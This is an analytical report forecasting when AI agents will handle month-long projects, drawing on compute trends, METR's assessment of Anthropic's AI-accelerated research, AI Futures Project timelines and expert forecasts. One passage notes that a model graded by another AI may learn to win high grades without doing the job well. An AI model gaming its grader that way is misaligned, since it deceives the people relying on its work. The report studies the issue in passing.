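Every projected date for month-long tasks depends on how fast time horizons keep doubling, which depends in turn on what has been driving the growth. Progress could slow if AI companies can't get the chips, electricity and money they need to keep adding computing power. Some recent gains may also come from a change in training that they can't repeat. But AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which could make each doubling arrive sooner.

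### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats computing power as the main cause of AI progress. The amount that goes into training the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 will need about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Epoch AI looked at each input that could run short:

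| Input | Growth per year | What the trend implies for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Total capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | Large jobs spread over several data centres |
| Electricity for leading AI models | 2.1 times | Gigawatts for one training run, close to the average demand of a large city |
| Training data | 2.7 times | More AI-generated data, images and video as good human writing runs short |
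| Revenue of AI companies | 3 times | Enough to justify a $200 billion computing cluster |

Epoch AI found no compelling reason to think any of these will stop the trend before 2030. Chips look like the tightest constraint, because training runs are growing faster than the total supply. The largest runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the supply grows 2.3-fold, a single run would need a quarter of all the chips by early 2029 and all of them by 2031. Rival companies and ordinary users need chips too, so growth in training would probably have to slow around the end of the decade. That would be too late to delay a one-month horizon in 2027 or 2028, but it could delay more reliable month-long work.

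Money could run short sooner if customers stopped finding improvements in the models worth paying for. Revenue pays for computing power, which improves the models and brings in more revenue, so losing revenue would slow the improvements. So far, revenue has grown quickly. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times over the part of 2026 that Todd covers.

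Epoch AI also lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely causes of a slowdown. AI companies could choose to slow down too. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, so a voluntary slowdown would need an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

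Computing power is a poor guide to which missing abilities AI systems will gain next. Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which more computing power had brought little improvement. About a year later, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. AI systems could gain the abilities they still lack for month-long projects just as suddenly, or those abilities could require an idea that nobody has had yet.

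### A gain that companies can make only once

Horizons began doubling faster in 2024, when companies started using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, a pair of straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

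Part of that speed may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing power. If its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while the total grew 4.5 times a year, the computing power for reinforcement learning would grow about 1,000 times, or 32 times a year. After that, the share could double only once more, and growth would fall back towards 4.5 times a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) thinks the real share is already so high that it may be impossible to double again.

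In the extreme case where horizons depend only on this spending, the doubling time in my example would lengthen from 3.6 months to 8.3. This is because growth of 32 times a year produces 2.3 times as many doublings as growth of 4.5 times a year.

 

If growth returned completely to its slower rate, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in spring 2028 instead of July 2027. They would reach it at 80% success between September 2029 and early 2030, which leaves almost no margin in the forecast for reliable work by 2030.

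Horizons showed no such slowdown by November 2026. One explanation is that other gains arrived in time to replace the first. OpenAI had trouble for about two years with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that fixing this let the company apply two years of accumulated research at once in 2026. If the steady trend consists of one-off gains like this, it will last only as long as companies keep finding new ones.

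Reinforcement learning also gets slower as tasks get longer, because a model has to finish an attempt before it receives a score. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree. If training needed 100 rounds of attempts that long, each building on the scores from the last, it would take 58 days. With attempts as long as MirrorCode's 19-day run, it would take more than five years. Companies can run thousands of attempts side by side, but that doesn't shorten the wait between rounds. To train faster, they would have to score unfinished work, make agents faster, or rely on skills from shorter tasks carrying over to longer ones.

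### Why each doubling could take less time

Each doubling in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete may require less improvement than the one before. To go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, an agent may have to learn to test its work, keep notes and abandon a failing approach. An agent that can complete month-long tasks must already do all of these well, so it may have little more to learn before it can complete two-month tasks. If so, the length of tasks that agents can complete will grow faster than exponentially even if the models improve at a constant rate.

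Error correction provides a more exact version of the argument. With e as the small share of steps an agent gets wrong and c as the share of errors it catches, as before, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of leaving no error is roughly

n = 0.69/(e(1 − c))

An agent that has an error rate of 1% and catches 90% of its errors can manage about 700 steps. Catching 95% doubles that to 1,400, and catching 97.5% doubles it again. The first doubling takes an improvement of 5 percentage points, the second 2.5, and the third 1.25. If the share of errors caught rises by the same number of points each year, each doubling takes less time than the last.

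The weakest assumption is that c, the share of errors the system catches, rises steadily. The last few errors, such as misunderstanding what the customer wanted, may be the hardest to catch. If halving the share of uncaught errors always takes the same effort, the length of projects the system can complete grows exponentially, not faster. Longer projects may also require new skills, such as keeping a plan consistent when its early results arrive weeks later.

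A small example shows how much this matters for the forecast. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

T = 10d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. The table starts from the horizons measured in autumn 2026 and sets d at 3.6 months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to a work-month | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
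| 40 hours (METR's tests, 50% success) | 2.1 | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| 2.5 hours (OpenAI's own tasks, 50%) | 6.1 | August 2028 | March 2028 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own tasks, 80%) | 9.7 | September 2029 | September 2028 |

The first date hardly moves because only two doublings remain before it, but the last date comes a year earlier. In this example, even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months. That would mean task length no longer limited what agents could do by late 2029, although infinitely many doublings are impossible in practice.

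METR reported a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, which fits neither steady growth nor a simple acceleration. A steady seven-month doubling time would have produced one in autumn 2027. If each doubling between GPT-2 and o3 had taken 10% less time than the one before, continuing that curve would have produced one around March 2026. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as its two straight lines, so the measurements aren't enough to tell which kind of growth is under way.

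### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Growth could also speed up because AI helps build better AI. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

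The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
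| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI's own work accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

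Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment also had no controlled comparison. METR compared Anthropic's present with its past, but the company had hired people, bought chips and changed its methods in between. Measuring AI's contribution directly would require comparing similar research teams working with and without it, and a company in close competition has little reason to arrange that.

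Even if the figure of 1.9 is right, it doesn't justify halving the latest doubling time for task length. Equal steps on the index roughly correspond to equal numbers of doublings in time horizon. Horizons doubled about every four months during METR's earlier period, so progress 1.9 times as fast would mean a doubling about every two months, but METR's November tests found a doubling time of 3.6 months. Those tests follow whichever company leads, and their long tasks are few and uncertain, but they suggest a much smaller speed-up across the industry than inside Anthropic.

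### A single jump or a lasting speed-up

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far stronger than its earlier models. If that release was a one-time jump, a line through the points before and after it would look like faster progress even though the underlying pace had not changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could support this reading, but that the scores of unreleased models count against it because they continue to rise faster than before. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and still needed a line about 1.6 times as steep afterwards. The jump may therefore explain part of the 1.9, but probably not all of it.

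A different one-off change could explain the steeper line. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, since they were still too weak. The progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

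This fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then. One Anthropic researcher favoured a non-AI factor, which the company redacted from the assessment that dprkay quotes. Results from 2027 should help settle the question, because growing help from AI should speed up Anthropic's improvement again, while a one-time gain would leave it improving at its new rate or slowing down.

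If AI is the main cause, it must be making researchers far more productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling overall progress requires finding better algorithms about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

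That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. If people led the other 74%, they would have to do more than seven times as much as they did without AI for total output to rise tenfold. AI assistance might achieve that in coding, but it seems a lot to expect in planning experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but code is only one part of research.

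Extra computing power for experiments would make the required speed-up smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that trains the final models, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have bought more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

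The difference matters for extrapolation because a company has to pay for every increase in computing power. AI assistance also costs money. dprkay estimates that token use at the 90th percentile of OpenAI researchers doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day, probably at public prices. After another year of growth at that rate, it would exceed $7 million a day. AI's help can still increase as models get better and cheaper, but spending on it can't keep growing that fast.

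Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Nearly all of this acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can score millions of attempts. METR's conclusion about Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks.

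The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It also involves writing code that a program can score, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a change. But if the finding is right, gains can fail to carry over even between two kinds of programming, which makes them less likely to carry over to starting a company.

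Other results are more encouraging. Anthropic says Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 26% to 76% corresponds to a ninefold increase in time horizon, or a doubling about every two months. The true improvement could be smaller, because Anthropic's staff may have changed which tasks they gave Claude, as OpenAI's researchers may have done. But vague instructions don't seem to have held back progress on code. The Remote Labor Index also shows rapid gains on freelance projects outside software.

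Those freelance projects have a client's brief and a finished product to judge, which makes them easier to train for than a venture with neither. Companies can extend reinforcement learning to such work by having people or other models grade it. But people grade slowly, and a model trained against an AI grader may learn to get high grades instead of doing the job well.

The evidence therefore suggests that progress on checkable work partly transfers to open-ended work, where agents remain well behind. Whether this gap changes matters more than how large it is now. If agents improved on OpenAI's in-house tasks at half the recent benchmark pace, they would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a work-month in mid-2030 instead of August 2028. On work that depends more on judgment, agents may start from a shorter time horizon and take even longer to reach a work-month.

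AI research could speed up before that gap closes, because much of the work can be checked. In a recurring Anthropic test, models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

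## Published forecasts and their record

Few forecasters have predicted when AI systems will be able to carry out month-long projects. Most have predicted something easier to measure, such as a benchmark score, or something much broader, such as AI that can do every job.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025 just after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt calculated that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by around August 2029 if the length of tasks it could do at that reliability doubled every 170 days. GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, which was 8.6 doublings short of a work-month. Greenblatt wasn't very confident about extrapolating that far.

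### How the AI Futures Model dates the Automated Coder

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The group first forecast a "superhuman coder", which AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In December 2025 it switched to the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when that will happen as follows:

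1. Take METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate and extend the trend.
2. Choose the time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding.
3. Work out how much effective compute a model needs to reach that horizon. Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.
4. Project when the leading company will have that much. This step allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's own contribution to research.
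5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a range of dates.

Each forecaster then uses their own judgment to adjust the model's result. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and companies might run short of training data.

The second step is largely guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. Those horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years even at four months per doubling. The assumed shape of the trend matters as much. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, each doubling comes more easily than the last. Replacing this with steady exponential growth delayed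 his forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a year. AI systems should therefore be able to do month-long software tasks well before the dates he forecasts for an Automated Coder.

### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. The last row in this table is for a harder milestone, an AI that can replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers.

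| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Superhuman coder | After 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The timelines lengthened in December 2025 mostly because the group corrected its method. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and it also contained a bug. The other three years came from newer estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower expected growth in computing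 power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement supported the cut. At four months per doubling, this cut alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

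If growth speeds up steadily, Kokotajlo's April forecast implies that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% success in late 2027, a few months earlier than a steady extrapolation of METR's November results. The best 80% horizon had reached three hours in April, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Reaching a working year by mid-2028, as Kokotajlo forecast, would take 9.4 more doublings, or one just under every three months on average. He gave the current pace as four months per doubling, so his forecast depended on growth speeding up. With a steady speed-up, each doubling would take about 8% less time than the last.

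### Measuring speed-up and revenue instead

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered time horizons a weak basis for its forecast. Nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI.

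The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over working without AI grows exponentially:

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(m/d)

Here u₀ is the uplift today, m is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other starting points and with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the group's corrected estimate from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

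| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound) | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The starting value therefore makes a difference of more than two and a half years at the slower pace, but this value is hard to measure. Anthropic's surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second was a geometric mean. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo reasoned that this wouldn't distort the growth rate unless the overestimate was growing.

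For the revenue method, the group noted that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about one year of progress at the current rate. The group extended that relationship and guessed how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. I give the agreement less weight because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing those inputs, but acknowledged that its existing views may have influenced the choices without it noticing. Lifland, however, saw the simple model's results before setting his own uplift figures.

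Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, used his version of the model to estimate a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Like all the group's forecasts since August, his assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. The actual chance is lower because governments or companies may choose to slow down.

### The November 2026 update

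On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

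Either milestone would go beyond METR's one-month mark. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to choose experiments and interpret the results, which agents still do poorly. An AI that could do all white-collar work could presumably also run a company, except for the physical and legal parts.

The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability below 4% for a speedup that large by November.

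Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027, or later if they also required an effect of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date is the least convincing, since fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached the new figure in time. This may mean that the world is on one of the model's fastest paths, or that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and reached no strong conclusions.

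In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as the new forecast requires. In an earlier calculation, he explained Anthropic's progress by supposing that AI made its researchers seven times faster. If that were true, he argues, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models. The trade-offs OpenAI's researchers chose in a survey imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Google DeepMind has also caught up in public models, although its published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Catching up should have been much harder if AI-assisted research gave the companies leading in it a decisive advantage.

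Tadepalli also points out that METR's evidence covers only AI research. An AI that surpassed every human at AI research might still lack the data it needs to learn other kinds of work. This objection matters a great deal for a project like starting a company, though little for month-long software tasks.

Other forecasters revised their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

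### Expert panels and prediction markets

Larger groups of forecasters have expected much slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month. The institute puts many of the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

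Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The leading models may have reached that level five months later, since METR's November tests imply that the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is seven to ten hours. Getting from eight hours to a work-month takes 4.4 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a work-month by mid-2032 even if it had reached eight hours only at the start of 2030.

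The panel expects general intelligence much later. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates are little help in forecasting month-long projects, because the experts evidently expect a long gap between AI doing a day of programming and AI doing everything people can do. The dates also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

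A question about very small companies is closer to the idea of an AI-run business. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and superforecasters by 2033. Such a company would still have people in charge, and its valuation might reflect investors' hopes more than its agents' work. It would also have to be far more successful than a start-up with some customers, so agents could be running ordinary small businesses long before this question resolves.

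As of August 2025, *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed an estimate of October 2029 for the first AI-generated book on the newspaper's best-seller list. On a related question, forecasters gave a 52% chance that a language model would write a best seller before 2030. But the book need not be a novel, and a famous name or a publicity campaign could put a bad book on the list. Forecasters gave only a 25% chance that, by 2050, AI would be the main author of at least a quarter of the novels that reach number one.

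METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what they would expect if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. It didn't ask when AI would be able to do this. Given such results, the median forecast for the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Better-than-human results on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected those by 2027. They saw a month of open-ended research as a more important threshold, but most still didn't expect it to lead to explosive progress.

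### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best measured horizon at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she set her forecast a little higher because growth might have sped up.

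Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous leader. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she didn't take the figure literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks ten months later, and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

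She argued in part that long tasks may be easier than their length suggests. A month-long software project can often be split into parts, such as a shop's checkout and its stock system, whereas several people can't usefully share the fixing of one small bug, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. If long projects generally split this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts.

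Cotra doubted that splitting long projects into smaller pieces would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues therefore suggested measuring long tasks by how quickly a large team could finish them. A project that takes one person a month but a team of ten a week would then count as a week-long task, which may be closer to its real difficulty for an AI agent.

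So far, Cotra's first forecast has held up better than her second. METR's November tests put the leading models at about 40 hours, at the upper end of her original range. Her original median of 24 hours was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, while her second forecast of 100 hours was too high by 1.3 doublings. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had added more open-ended tasks and her second forecast was about the kind of tasks in the older tests. Still, it is a reason to be wary of revising a forecast after one striking result, as many forecasters did again in November.

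### Who expected too little

Todd's October 2026 review compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened. Todd was on the expert panel and was more optimistic about progress than most of its members, so where the table gives his forecast, the typical panel forecast was further from the outcome.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
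| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
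| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When ability grows exponentially, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% is likely to go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

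The six results are not fully independent. Reasoning models improved quickly at both mathematics and programming, so a forecaster who expected that progress to slow would have been wrong about several questions at once. The results therefore give less reason than six independent ones would to expect the next forecast to be too slow as well.

Some forecasts overestimated progress in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August of that year, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. His later forecast of one doubling every 170 days was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, models would have reached three hours in December 2026 at that rate, but they did so eight months earlier.

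### From benchmark errors to real projects

Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress on benchmarks are only partial evidence that they are also underestimating how soon AI will carry out real month-long projects. Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics, where a program or a proof can settle whether an answer is right. They were closer on the use of AI at work, and most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

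For a while, progress was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure their group has since raised to between 70% and 90%. But a critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. AI's boost to research, which is closer to real work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that, on METR's assessment, that boost was five months ahead of the scenario. The boost may have grown that quickly, but much of the change could also be due to the difficulty of measuring it.

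Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, another measure outside the laboratory. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Customers clearly find the models useful, but they pay for millions of short tasks as well as long ones, so revenue can grow fast without agents finishing whole projects.

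The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that anyone who came to share this view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. Their argument is mainly about how slowly organisations adopt new technology, so fast progress on benchmarks doesn't refute it. For the same reason, it is a better argument against companies handing month-long projects to AI by 2030 than against AI being able to do them.

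Forecasts about whole projects are also hard to score. Richard Ngo's prediction of publishable AI-written books by the end of 2025 is one of the few whose deadline has passed. It is still unclear whether he was right, because outsiders don't know how much of the withdrawn novel *Shy Girl* was a person's work.

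## Economic and safety stakes

At $144 an hour, the rate METR used for a Google engineer, a work-month of programming costs about $24,000. If agents could do the same work for hundreds or a few thousand dollars, many projects that aren't worth doing today would become worthwhile, such as a booking system for a single clinic or a tool for one laboratory experiment. A company could also order three versions of a program and keep the best. But an agent that can work for a month without supervision can do more damage before anyone notices.

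### The price of a finished project

Some projects already cost this little, such as the copy of gotree that Claude Opus 4.7 made for $251. Spending inside AI companies is far higher. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up from the figure of just over $600 that OpenAI gave for mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day.

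The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, roughly twice the cost of an eight-hour day from the Google engineer, which is about $1,150. Over a work-month the agents would cost about $50,000, though OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. Dividing $2,400 by the average daily running time of 45.6 hours gives about $53 per agent-hour, which is a rough figure because it mixes a median with an average. It also isn't the price of a finished project, since agents may spend many of those hours on work that nobody keeps.

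That price depends on how often attempts fail and how long people spend checking them. If a company repeats a project until it gets an acceptable result, the expected cost is

C = (a + wk)/p

where a is the machine cost of one attempt, w is the hourly cost of the person who checks it, k is the number of hours that person spends, and p is the success rate. With attempts at $1,000 each and checking at $144 an hour, the formula gives these costs:

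| Success rate | Automatic test only | 8 hours of checking | 40 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,250 | $2,700 | $8,450 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $4,300 | $13,500 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $10,800 | $33,800 |

Only the last figure exceeds the $24,000 that a person would cost. But when checking takes a working week, it makes up 85% of the cost of each attempt, so cheaper tokens would save little.

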